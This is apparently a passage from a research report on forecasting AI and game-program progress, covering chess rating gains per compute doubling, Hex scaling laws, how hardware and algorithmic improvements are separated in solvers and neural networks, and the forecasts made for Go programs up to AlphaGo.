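From the sixth doubling to the twelfth, the measured gain per doubling halved, but the faster copy's advantage in decisive games fell only slightly, so more frequent draws account for most of that decline. Draws explain less of the decline over the first six doublings, when the faster copy's advantage in decisive games also fell steeply.

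The choice of openings also affects the measured gap between two programs, even when their thinking time stays the same. *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the Stockfish project, reports matches between Stockfish 17 and the older Stockfish 14 at 60 seconds a game plus 0.6 seconds a move. The newer version was 164 points stronger when games began from positions that favoured one side, which leads to fewer draws, but only 72 points stronger with ordinary openings.

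Matches between copies of one program may also exaggerate the benefit of speed. Nerici (2003) argued in a forum discussion that the copy that searches deeper finds everything its opponent finds and a little more. A program has no such guarantee against a variety of opponents, and he expected the gain to be smaller still against people. The discussion began with a claim that the Swedish rating list, which mixes many different programs, implied 35 points per doubling instead of the usually quoted 50 or 80. Grace estimated an even smaller gain of 0 to 30 points from the doubling of processor speed in the list's 2008 hardware change, after subtracting the gains from extra cores and a newer operating system.

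Self-play can exaggerate the gain from every doubling, but that alone would not make the gains shrink from one doubling to the next. The Stockfish project's matches help here because they pitted Stockfish 14, with more and more time, against a different version, Stockfish 17, whose time stayed fixed. The table shows Stockfish 14's average gain per doubling as its time rose eightfold.

| Openings | Starting from 10 seconds a game | Starting from 60 seconds a game |
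|---|---|---|
| Favouring one side | 61 | 39 |
| Ordinary | 41 | 21 |

The gains are smaller at the slower pace with both sets of openings, even though the opponent was not a copy. In an older test on the same page, a single version of Stockfish played against itself, and eight times as much time was worth 218 points, or 73 per doubling, starting from 60 seconds a game. This is well above the 39 and 21 in the table and fits Nerici's argument, although the versions and openings also differed.

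A third possibility is that programmers tune their programs for particular speeds. Hippke points out that Stockfish's developers test most changes in very fast games, because each change takes thousands of games to test, and that the major competitions use longer ones. Programs examine millions of positions per move in both, and as far as he knows nobody optimises a program to examine a few thousand. A modern program may therefore play worse than it could at very low speeds, which would make the first few doublings look unusually valuable. This could explain part of the steep end of his curve, but not why gains keep shrinking at the speeds developers care about, or why they shrank for Belle.

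The gain from a doubling also varied by program. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, one forum member found that Komodo gained about 81 points from a doubling at a few seconds a move, while Gaviota's gain levelled off at around 125.

### Chess knowledge and selective search

Hans Berliner of the Hitech group compared programs with different amounts of chess knowledge and found that the strength gained from extra speed depends on that knowledge. A program searches ahead to some limit and then judges the positions it has reached, so looking further ahead helps less if it misjudges them. A forecaster therefore could not measure the gain on Belle and assume that it would apply to a machine that judged positions differently.

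Changes in search methods also caused problems for estimates in points per ply. Belle examined all moves to the same depth, but later programs search promising moves deeply and others only briefly. In the forum discussion *Computer Chess Strength*, Robert Hyatt said that an extra ply had come to be worth only about 50 points. It also required much less additional search time than before, often less than a doubling. He put the gain from a doubling of speed at 50 to 70 points, a bit lower than thirty years earlier and still decreasing.

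According to the Stockfish project's figures, Stockfish 17 examined about 630,000 positions to reach a depth of 20 from the starting position and 6.3 million to reach 30. Each extra ply therefore multiplied the work by only about 1.26, so doubling the work added about three plies. At Belle's branching factor, searching three plies deeper would have required 166 times as much speed. Stockfish does not search every line 30 plies deep when it reports a depth of 30, and Laskos calls the displayed depth "pretty meaningless". Points per doubling is still a usable measure for such programs because it does not depend on what counts as a ply.

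### A scaling law from Hex

Chess experiments usually vary the time a finished program spends choosing each move. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, also varied the amount of computing used to train the program. He used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and try to connect opposite sides of a board, and repeated the experiment on boards of different sizes. A bigger board makes the game harder without changing the rules.

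Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns a game entirely by playing against itself. He saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and had them play about 700 million games. Unlike chess, Hex has a program, MoHex, that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, so he could set perfect play at a rating of zero and measure how far below it each network was.

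On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training computation followed the same S-shaped curve. It stayed flat while the networks played almost at random, then rose in a straight line against the logarithm of computation, and flattened again at perfect play. Along the straight part:

rating gain = 500 × log₁₀(later computation / earlier computation)

Ten times the computation added about 500 points, and a doubling added about 150. These gains were the same for all board sizes. According to Jones, a player with twice its opponent's computation wins roughly two games in three.

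Jones compares this with a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player who draws r times as many numbers as its opponent wins with probability r / (r + 1), which the Elo formula converts into a lead of 400 × log₁₀(r) points. A player with twice the computation therefore wins two games in three and leads by about 120 points, whatever the starting level. Jones suggests that playing Hex might amount to picking the best strategy from a pool that grows with computation, but he treats the resemblance as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

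Hex also lets us check the role of draws, because every game has a winner. The gain per doubling stayed constant over most of the range and shrank only near perfect play. This fits the evidence from Houdini that draws caused much of the later flattening in chess, although Jones's line is for computation used in training and Houdini's is for computation used in choosing moves.

The most useful result for forecasters was that a curve fitted only to smaller boards accurately predicted the results on bigger ones. Each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. Training a network to nearly perfect play on a 9 × 9 board took about three hours on one graphics card, so a 10 × 10 board should take about 21. Newborn's rule required measurements from the game in question, but Jones could estimate how much computation a harder version would take before anyone trained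 a network on it.

He also found that ten times as much computation in training could replace about fifteen times as much during play. Neumann and Gros later found a relation between computation and rating in Connect Four and Pentago similar to the one in Hex (*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, 2024), but all three are small games with simple rules.

### Forecasting from a known speed

The rule worked best when a program's design stayed the same and its new speed was close to speeds already tested. A team planning to run Houdini twice as fast could read the likely gain from Laskos's table. For a recent top program, the Stockfish project's matches suggest about 20 to 60 points per doubling, depending on the openings and the time allowed.

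Over many doublings, the forecast depended heavily on how many points each was assumed to add. In 1990 Deep Thought's designers expected a thousandfold speed-up, which is about ten doublings. At Newborn's 100 points per doubling, the machine's rating would have risen from 2552 to about 3550. The 35 points claimed for the Swedish list would have taken it to about 2900, much closer to Regan's estimate of 2850 for Deep Blue in 1997. This is a loose test, since Deep Blue may not have achieved the full thousandfold gain and its designers changed more than its speed.

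Laskos eventually gave up making general statements about the value of a doubling. In 2020 he wrote in *Doubling of time control* that the value depends on the openings, the opponents and how a rating list treats draws. He also withdrew his rating ceiling for a perfect program. Such a program never makes a losing move, but it may set no traps, so it could draw with weak opponents that an imperfect program would beat and end up with a lower rating than the imperfect program.

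The rule did not cover new algorithms, because every experiment of this kind holds the program fixed and changes only its speed or depth. The Stockfish project played nine successive versions against one another at the same time limit, and most new versions added between 30 and 100 points. Stockfish 12, the first to evaluate positions with a neural network, added about 175. Testing the previous version at every possible speed would not have predicted this gain.

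In July 2017 Laskos guessed that a program that judged positions the same way as the best programs then would need to search about twice as deep to reach a rating of 3,700 to 3,800. By November 2020 Stockfish 12, running on eight processors, was rated about 3,700 in fast games and had lost only 13 of 1,390.

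## Separating better hardware from better algorithms

When a program's rating rises 50 points a year, the gain usually comes from both faster computers and algorithmic progress, which means better performance from the same hardware. A forecaster can extend the overall trend without separating the two if both continue at the same pace, but needs to separate them if one may slow down.

Suppose a program is 400 points below the champion and gains 50 points a year, so it should catch up in 8 years. Chip makers then announce that computers will improve only half as fast. If hardware supplied 25 of the 50 points, the program will now gain 37.5 points a year and need 10.7 years to catch up. If hardware supplied 40 of the 50, the program will gain 30 points a year and need 13.3 years.

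Researchers have separated the effects of hardware and algorithms in three ways. The first is subtraction. They estimate how much progress faster hardware should have produced and credit the rest to algorithms. In chess, they base the estimate on the number of rating points gained each time computer speed doubles. This method needs little data, but any error in the hardware estimate makes the estimate for algorithms wrong by the same amount.

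A more direct method is to run old and new programs on the same machine, if the old programs still exist and work. Researchers can also hold performance fixed and measure how much less computation newer methods need to reach it. This second method suits systems that learn from data, because training computation is a large part of their cost.

### Grace's survey of six fields

Grace mainly used subtraction to separate hardware gains from algorithmic ones. Her 2013 survey was meant to inform a debate about what would happen after machines reached human-level intelligence. If such machines could improve their own algorithms, the speed of their self-improvement would depend on how quickly algorithms improve and whether they do so smoothly or in jumps. She looked at how algorithms had improved in six fields and called the result a collection of first glances.

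Grace's most detailed data came from competitions for SAT solvers, programs that take a logical formula and determine whether some choice of true and false for its variables makes the whole formula true. The organisers ran the entrants on identical computers in 2007 and 2009 and on slightly different ones in 2011, so nearly all the improvement came from the programs. Grace found that the best times on 189 problems used in consecutive competitions fell by an average of 35 per cent over two years, or 19 per cent a year. The annual fall was 13 per cent between 2007 and 2009 and 36 per cent between 2009 and 2011. Times fell by 24 per cent a year on problems that had taken more than 100 seconds, compared with 9 per cent on those that had taken less than one second.

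The organisers publish these problems, so programmers might have tuned their solvers to them. Grace doubted that this mattered much, because she found faster progress on randomly generated problems, which change every time. Her figures only partly support this, since times on the random problems fell by 29 per cent a year at the 75th percentile of difficulty but by only 12 per cent at the 25th.

Factoring was harder to analyse. The largest number anyone had factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222, or 5.5 digits a year. But the processor time used for each record had also grown about ten-thousandfold since 1990. To isolate the contribution of algorithms, Grace needed to know how large a number a fixed amount of computation could factor in each year, but she didn't have that data.

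In machine learning, she found that gains in percentage accuracy were shrinking rapidly. For example, programs that analyse the grammar of sentences reached 90 per cent accuracy in 1992 and 93.2 per cent in 2008, although the tests were not strictly comparable. She found faster recent progress on some vision tasks. She did not split these gains between hardware and algorithms.

Speed-ups multiply, so a comparison of the two causes uses logarithms:

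relative contribution = log(speed-up from algorithms) / log(speed-up from hardware)

The table applies this to Grace's data. For SAT and mixed integer programming, it assumes that hardware speed doubled every two years, roughly the rate at which the number of components on a chip has long grown (Moore's law).

| Field | Gain from algorithms | Relative to hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, industrial and handcrafted problems | 19% less time a year | 61% |
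| SAT, random problems | 12–29% less time a year | 37–99% |
| Chess | About half of the rating gain | About 100% |
| Fusion energy simulations | About the same as hardware | About 100% |
| One type of linear programming | 3,300× (hardware 1,600×) | 110% |
| Mixed integer programming | Speed doubled every year | 200% |
| Simulations of magnetic spin systems | 10 million× (hardware 1,000×) | 233% |

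Grace concluded that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as hardware, which would make them responsible for a third to a half of total progress. (Go, covered in a later section, gave a similar result to chess.) The range is a judgement about noisy data rather than a calculated average. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated it "with low confidence" and noted that nobody there had recently examined the topic carefully. The range is also of little use for judging progress in machine learning, the field that later mattered most to AI forecasters, because Grace had no breakdown between hardware and algorithms for that field.

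The larger figures tend to come from fields in which someone chose the examples after they had improved. Grace trusted competitions over histories compiled afterwards because of this bias. The fusion and spin-system figures appeared in a 2004 report arguing for funding large simulations, so its writers had a reason to feature fast-improving algorithms. Mixed integer programming had drawn attention because of its speed-ups. Grace advised readers to consider an author's motives in such cases.

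SAT solving shows how large this bias can be. João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, collected historical solving times to illustrate how fast the field had progressed. One of his problems took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, an average speed-up of 5.6 times a year. Solving the competition problems got about 1.2 times faster a year. Part of the difference may come from hardware, since it is unclear which computers he used. Grace still found such examples useful as an indication of how fast progress can be at the upper end.

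### The 2008 jump in the Swedish list

The Swedish chess ratings jumped in 2008, when the association's new computers and Deep Rybka 3 arrived together. The jump is a good test of using subtraction to separate hardware gains from algorithmic gains, because someone who saw only the Swedish list could credit all of it to either the computers or the program.

Grace estimated the effect of the hardware in two ways. First, the average program gained 120 points, though most of these programs had not changed. Second, the rating lists that had kept their hardware showed smaller jumps than the Swedish list, by roughly the same amount. This agreement makes the figure fairly credible. Subtracting 120 from the jump of about 200 points leaves about 80 for Deep Rybka 3 beyond a normal year's progress.

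Subtraction worked much less well when she tried to divide the 120 points further. From other tests, she estimated that moving from a 32-bit to a 64-bit operating system added about 30 points and that each doubling of processors added 30 to 60. The fourfold increase in cores would then account for 60 to 120 points, leaving −30 to 30 for processor speed. She gave 0 to 30, presumably because faster processors should not make a program weaker. The errors in the estimates for the operating system and the cores are as large as the effect of processor speed that she was trying to find.

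### Old and new programs on the same machine

Makers of optimisation software could avoid this problem because they had kept their old programs. Linear programming finds the best plan within set limits, such as the cheapest production schedule. In mixed integer programming, some quantities must be whole numbers, as when an airline assigns aircraft. In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, Bixby credits George Dantzig with the key contribution to computing such plans, in work that began in 1947.

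The best-known test used a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. Gurobi (2015), a company that sells solvers, reported how long three versions of the solver CPLEX took on the same 2.0 GHz Pentium 4 computer. The 1988 version needed 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds. Changes in software alone made the solver 43,500 times faster in fifteen years, slightly more than doubling its speed every year.

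This was one model, and a different one might have improved much less. The yearly rates match those of a production-planning example in Grace's survey, and she thought someone had very likely chosen that example for its large speed-up. Bixby also tested CPLEX versions from 1991 to 2007 on 1,852 real-world problems. This set was much broader, though he had removed many problems he considered too easy and a few too hard.

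Other researchers later quoted totals for the whole period. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) gives a 580,000-fold speed-up from better mixed integer solvers between 1991 and 2013, and about 320,000-fold from hardware between 1993 and 2013. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) extends both figures to 2015, giving 780,000-fold for solvers and about 570,000-fold for hardware, and multiplies them for a combined speed-up of around 450 billion. These researchers were proposing the solvers for use in statistics, so they had an interest in showing how practical the solvers had become.

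Solver progress may also have slowed after 2013. According to these figures, solvers became about 1.8 times faster each year up to 2013 but only about 1.16 times faster in each of the next two years. A forecaster who averaged the 2015 total over the whole period would miss this. Two published totals are weak evidence of a slowdown, though, especially if their compilers used different tests.

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran a controlled comparison of new SAT solvers on an old computer with old solvers on a new one. The old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor from 1999, and the new one was a server bought in 2019. The researchers tested three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, giving each solver 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average share of problems solved.

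| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 46.8% | 95.5% |

The new solvers on the old computer did slightly better than the old solvers on the new one. The two groups tied on the number of problems that at least one solver in each group could solve, with 124 each. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

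The result depends on which programs represent the past. Two other solvers, from 1998 and 2000, solved only 9 and 19 problems on the new computer, so a team of these two would have lost badly to the new solvers. The choice of problems also matters. The researchers wanted problems that old solvers could handle but that were still hard for new ones, and most came from competitions held after the old solvers had appeared. All the programs also ran under modern operating systems, so the experiment did not measure improvements in operating systems.

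Researchers have since made a similar comparison for linear and mixed integer programming, using solvers from around 2001 and 2020. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, describes this kind of work as part of a wider literature that finds advances in algorithms roughly equal to advances in hardware.

For chess, Hippke tried the comparison in both directions. His earlier experiment, in which he slowed down Stockfish 8, implied that the program would have played at a rating of around 3,000 on a home computer from 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov. A better program could therefore have beaten Kasparov on a desktop, without the specialised hardware that IBM needed.

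*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* tested old programs on modern computers. It began with Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, which lost all 1,000 games against a modern version of Stockfish. The gap between them was 1,129 rating points, at which Rebel was expected to draw only one game in about 2,200. Testing two programs on the same machine is impractical when the gap is this large, because the weaker one hardly ever scores.

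Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over that period, a good home processor became about eight times faster at running the program. Stockfish 3 gained 189 rating points from an eightfold increase in computation, but it needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13. The gap between the two versions was 379 points on a list with many different programs and 631 in Stockfish's own matches. Hippke divided 189 by each gap and concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50 per cent of the progress in chess programs.

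Hippke's estimates of the hardware share are probably too high. Both gaps compare the versions at equal computing power, so they include only the gain from software. Adding the gain from hardware to the total lowers the hardware share to 189 / (189 + 379), or 33 per cent, on the first measure and to 23 per cent on the second. Counted in doublings of computation, better software was worth five and better hardware supplied three, which puts the hardware share at 38 per cent. By any of these measures, algorithms contributed more than hardware in this period. Hippke tested only one family of programs, in games of 30 seconds or less. He expected the result to hold in longer games but did not show that it would.

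### How many algorithms improve

Solver tests were influential well beyond optimisation. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that in many areas gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Sherry and Thompson (2021) object in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* that the council based this claim on linear solvers, a single example that might not be typical.

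To get a less selective sample, they went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and found 113 families of algorithms, where a family is a set of methods for the same problem, such as sorting a list. They included only methods that guarantee an exact answer, and counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case growth in the number of steps as the input gets larger. For example, replacing an algorithm that sorts n items in about n² steps with one that needs about n log n counts as an improvement.

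The size of such an improvement depends on the size of the problem. Using logarithms to base 2, n² is about 100 times n log n at n = 1,000 and about 50,000 times at n = 1 million. Sherry and Thompson therefore calculated average yearly improvement at several problem sizes and compared it with a standard processor benchmark from 1978 to 2017.

| Size of problem (n) | Median improvement a year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
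|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The median algorithm family would outpace hardware only on problems with more than about a trillion items. Nearly half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large problems, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, mostly because someone replaced an algorithm whose running time grew exponentially. A forecaster who generalised from a few famous algorithms could badly overestimate or underestimate progress.

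Most of these gains came in large, infrequent steps, whereas hardware improved smoothly. Grace had found relatively smooth progress over periods of a few years. The two findings are compatible because a solver or chess program combines many methods and its developers keep making small practical changes, while Sherry and Thompson's measure includes only changes that improve the worst case.

An algorithm whose number of steps grows more slowly with problem size could also be useless in practice if that number were multiplied by a huge constant, as with some matrix multiplication methods that nobody appears to have put into use. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the full number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65 per cent of the families, and generally found no such increase in the multiplier. Their survey excludes chess programs and machine learning because these don't guarantee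 an exact answer, so it gives no rate of improvement for the systems AI forecasters usually care about.

### Computation needed to match AlexNet

In *AI and Efficiency* (2020), OpenAI held performance fixed at the accuracy of AlexNet, an image recognition network from 2012, and looked for the least computation anyone had needed to train a network to that level by each later date. The researchers mostly used public reimplementations of published networks.

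Training AlexNet took 3.1 teraflop/s-days. A teraflop/s-day is a day of computing at a trillion operations a second. To reach the same accuracy, a 2014 network needed 0.71 teraflop/s-days, a 2017 network 0.15, and a 2019 network 0.069. The 2019 network needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compares this with the 11-fold gain that hardware would have made over the same years at the original pace of Moore's law. On the logarithmic comparison used above, algorithms contributed 158 per cent as much as hardware.

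This result depends on the starting point. AlexNet's developers could have stopped training earlier and still reached the required accuracy. If they had passed through their training images only 62 times, the gain would have been 30-fold. The choice of target accuracy matters even more. According to *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, Erdil and Besiroglu found in 2022 that the estimated halving time could vary by about a factor of ten depending on the target.

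OpenAI found faster gains over shorter periods on other tasks. A newer translation system surpassed an influential one from three years earlier with 61 times less training computation, and a rerun of training for OpenAI's Dota 2 video game program took a fifth of the original computation three months later. The researchers cautioned that they had few data points and did not know whether the trend would extend to other tasks. They also counted only the final training run, not the computation used in the experiments that led to it. And because the method starts with a system that already works, it does not measure the gain from the breakthrough that first made the result feasible.

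Developers can also use more computation by spending more on it. OpenAI's earlier analysis *AI and Compute* (2018) estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years would have produced only about a sevenfold increase, so most of the growth must have come from larger budgets, longer runs, and more chips, including some better suited to the work. A forecaster who counts all of this growth as hardware progress and extrapolates it is assuming that budgets will keep growing too.

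### Algorithms that need fast hardware

In *AI and Efficiency*, OpenAI describes gains from hardware and algorithms as multiplicative. The estimate of a 450-billion-fold speed-up for solvers rests on the same assumption, which would hold if a better algorithm gave the same advantage on every machine. But some algorithms help only with a lot of computing power.

In an invented example, an old algorithm needs n² steps to process n items and a new one needs 1,000 × n. A slow machine performs a million steps a second and a fast one performs 10 billion. The table gives the number of items each combination can process in a second.

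| | Slow machine | Fast machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| New algorithm | 1,000 | 10 million |

Total progress, from the top left of the table to the bottom right, is 10,000-fold. Upgrading the algorithm first adds nothing, so the machine gets all the credit. Upgrading the machine first brings a 100-fold gain, and the algorithm then adds another 100-fold, so each gets half the credit. Both calculations are correct, so there is no single answer to how much of the progress came from the algorithm.

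The fixed-performance method has a similar problem. The new algorithm needs 100 times less computation to match what the old one achieves on the fast machine, but the old one needs 10,000 times more to match what the new one achieves there. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* warns that people often confuse these two quantities and that there is little reliable experimental evidence on how much they differ.

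The SAT challenge fits this pattern. The old solvers on the old computer solved 26.3 per cent of the problems. New hardware alone multiplied that share by 1.52, and new solvers alone multiplied it by 1.78. Multiplying the two gains would give 71 per cent, but the new solvers on the new computer reached 95.5 per cent. The faster computer also helped some solvers much more than others. Grasp, from 1996, went from 73 problems solved to 76, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. Fichte and colleagues suspect that some recent solvers did poorly on the old computer partly because their developers had tuned them for modern hardware.

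This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the share of problems solved doesn't measure speed. Suppose new hardware and new solvers each give a tenfold speed-up, and many problems need a fiftyfold speed-up to be solved within the time limit. Neither improvement alone would solve these problems, but the hundredfold speed-up from both would, even though neither improvement increases the speed-up from the other.

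Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the assumption more directly on language models. They wanted to explain an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* that training had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without many of the innovations from those years and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss, or prediction error. The separate gains multiplied to a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. This suggests that improvements can overlap with one another as well as interact with hardware.

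They then compared two designs at different scales. The older design, the LSTM, reads text in order and keeps a running memory. The transformer, introduced in 2017, can directly relate all the words in a passage to one another. It needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending the two curves to 2017 training budgets gave the transformer an advantage of about 77-fold.

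Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 computing budgets, all the innovations they considered together produced a gain of about 3,360-fold. They attribute 88 per cent of it, measured in logarithms, to two changes whose value grew with scale: the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. At very small computing budgets, they put the gain at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they attribute to hardware over ten years.

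The 3,360-fold figure depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in these experiments had only about 29 million adjustable parameters. Researchers have also spent far more effort learning to scale transformers than LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. The original 22,000-fold figure is still 6.5 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data, and they cite Patel and Han, who argued in September 2026 that recent progress in this kind of training comes mostly from data.

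Some improvements did fit the simple split. As computation increased, an early version of the transformer and one with later refinements improved at almost the same rate, so the refinements gave a roughly constant advantage. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on the algorithm, and a forecaster can check this by testing old and new methods at several scales.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers, all with one refinement that gives a constant twofold gain. The models' efficiency appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year when the baseline is an LSTM, because larger models benefit more from the transformer design. It does not grow if the baseline is a transformer without the refinement. An LSTM baseline could therefore show rapid algorithmic progress for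 years after researchers had stopped finding better algorithms, as long as models kept getting larger.

This changes the chess forecast at the start of the section. There, halving hardware growth cut the program's gain from 50 points a year to only 37.5, because the 25 points from algorithms were assumed to continue regardless. If those points also depended on growing computing power, the gain could fall to 25 points a year, and the program would need 16 years to catch up instead of 10.7.

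## Forecasts for Go and Atari games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Progress in Go programs was harder to forecast than progress in chess programs because for decades few Go programs entered human tournaments, so they had no ratings on the human scale. Estimates of their past strength have to rely on handicap games, informed guesses and, later, an online server.

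### Handicap stones and dan ranks

When two Go players are unequal, the weaker one may place several extra stones before play begins. The number of stones needed to make the game even measures the gap between them. Each amateur rank is worth about one stone, and the ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate series of nine dan ranks, which are much closer together.

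computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* puts all of these on one scale. It treats a professional rank as a third of a stone, a 9-dan professional as equal to an amateur 9 dan, and a handicap of n stones as worth n − ½. At the end of 1997, for example, three Taiwanese trainee professionals, whom the site rates at 6 dan, each gave the leading program Handtalk 11 stones. Two of the three lost, so Handtalk was playing at about 6 kyu.

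In the 2000s, programs began to play on KGS, a Go server that ranked them by their results against its human users. Grace reports that people generally agreed these ranks were a good measure of strength. However, the ranks did not control for hardware, and programmers tended to use more powerful machines in more important competitions.

### One stone a year

Grace concluded in 2013 that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. For the early years she had only estimates from the programmer David Fotland and a Go wiki, and Fotland warned that the data were poor.

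The Ing Challenge provides firmer evidence for the 1990s. Until 2000, the winner of a computer tournament played strong teenagers for prizes that grew as the handicap shrank. Programs improved by slightly less than a stone a year, but unevenly, partly because the contest measured progress only in steps of two stones. The handicap they needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change in another three. On the Go server KGS, the program Zen19 gained close to one dan a year from 2009 to 2013.

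This average conceals a change of method. A chess program can judge a position fairly well by counting pieces, but Go programmers had no such cheap measure, so searching deeper did not help much. According to computer-go.info, faster processors had little effect on Go programs between about 2000 and 2006. Monte Carlo tree search then made computing power useful again. A program using this method judges a move by playing many partly random games from it to the end and counting the wins. UCT, a version introduced in 2006, picks the next move to try by finding the highest value of:

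wins / tries + c × √(ln(total tries) / tries)

The first term favours moves that have done well, the second favours moves the program has rarely tried, and c sets the balance between them. A faster computer can play more of these games in the same time, and several processors can share the work.

Grace cites two experiments on how much the extra games improved play. In 2008, researchers repeatedly doubled the number of games simulated per move by MoGo, one of the best programs, and by FatMan, a much weaker one. Programmers did the same for Pachi in 2011. Each doubling added about 100 Elo points in the middle of the range and, as in chess, fewer at the top. MoGo played as well with 64 games per move as FatMan did with 1,024, so by this measure its better software had the same effect as four doublings.

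### Extending the trend to the top professionals

In March 2013 Crazy Stone, a program by Rémi Coulom, beat the 9-dan professional Yoshio Ishida with a four-stone handicap. A year later it beat another 9-dan, Norimoto Yoda, with the same handicap. On computer-go.info's scale, either win puts the program at 9 − 3.5 = 5.5 dan, 3.5 stones below the top professionals. If it gained one stone a year, it would reach their level in September 2016, counting from the 2013 game, or September 2017, counting from the 2014 game.

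Two games are a weak basis for a starting point, and neither professional was still among the best in the world. The pace is also uncertain. Handtalk's result in 1997 and Crazy Stone's in 2014 are about 10 stones and 16 years apart, or only 0.6 stones a year. At that rate, an extrapolation from 2014 does not reach 9 dan until about 2020.

Few people published a calculation of this kind before the event. Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), knew of no rigorous effort to collect expert opinion on Go, but he gathered several individual forecasts. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the programs' progress and predicted the event would come in four years. Coulom told Wired in 2014 that a win over the best players was about a decade away. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of poker, said it would take five years at most. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of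 Deep Blue's designers, wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2007 that brute-force search could produce a champion-level Go machine within ten years.

| Forecaster | Made in | Basis | Date given | Compared with March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu | 2007 | Faster brute-force search | By 2017 | Correct |
| Yamashita | 2011 | Trend in programs' strength | 2015 | 1 year early |
| Coulom | 2014 | Judgement | About 2024 | 8 years late |
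| Bowling | 2015 | Judgement | By 2020 | Correct |

Hsu predicted the date correctly but not the method. AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, added two neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. A policy network suggested promising moves, and a value network estimated who was winning. DeepMind trained them on games between people on the KGS Go server and then on games AlphaGo played against itself.

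In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, in all five formal games and three of five faster informal ones. The result, announced in January 2016, was "very shocking", according to 361points' *Thoughts on AlphaGo*. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1.

Brundage made his own projection just before the Lee match. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware with two seconds a move. He assumed that extra time would help as much as extra graphics chips and extended the curve to about five minutes a move. This gave AlphaGo a rating of around 3,500, close to Lee's. The increase in time is about seven doublings, and the starting rating was somewhat above 3,000, so he was assuming a gain of fewer than 70 points per doubling. He gave AlphaGo "a very good chance", partly because DeepMind was also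 improving the program itself.

The date at which programs passed the best human depends on which player they are compared with. The World Economic Forum (2017) put the rating of Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, at about 3,700, some 200 points above Brundage's figure for Lee. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, chose 2017, the year AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. She accepted that a short match did not prove AlphaGo was the better player, but noted that a new version that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version he had faced. If the May version could win just over 11 per cent of its games against Ke Jie, she argued, the October version should win more than half. This assumes that an advantage over another program carries over fully to people, which was doubtful in chess.

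### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

*AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who argues that AlphaGo contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI technology "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". In his view, a forecaster could have found gradual precursors to every part of AlphaGo without finding a smooth rise on a graph of playing strength.

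AI Impacts counts a jump worth 10 to 100 years of earlier progress as moderate. Grace's history of Go for the group dates the milestones but doesn't give the size of AlphaGo's jump, which can be estimated from the record in the same way. If programs had gained one stone a year after Crazy Stone's 2014 game, the best would have reached 7.5 dan by March 2016. Lee was at 9 dan, so a program that matched him was 1.5 stones higher, a jump worth 1.5 years of progress. At 0.6 stones a year, the jump was worth almost four years. AlphaGo was probably stronger than Lee, but even two more stones would make the jump worth only about seven years at the slower rate. By this measure, the win over Fan Hui was hardly a surprise, since his rank converts to 6⅔ dan, slightly below the 7.1 dan expected by October 2015 at one stone a year.

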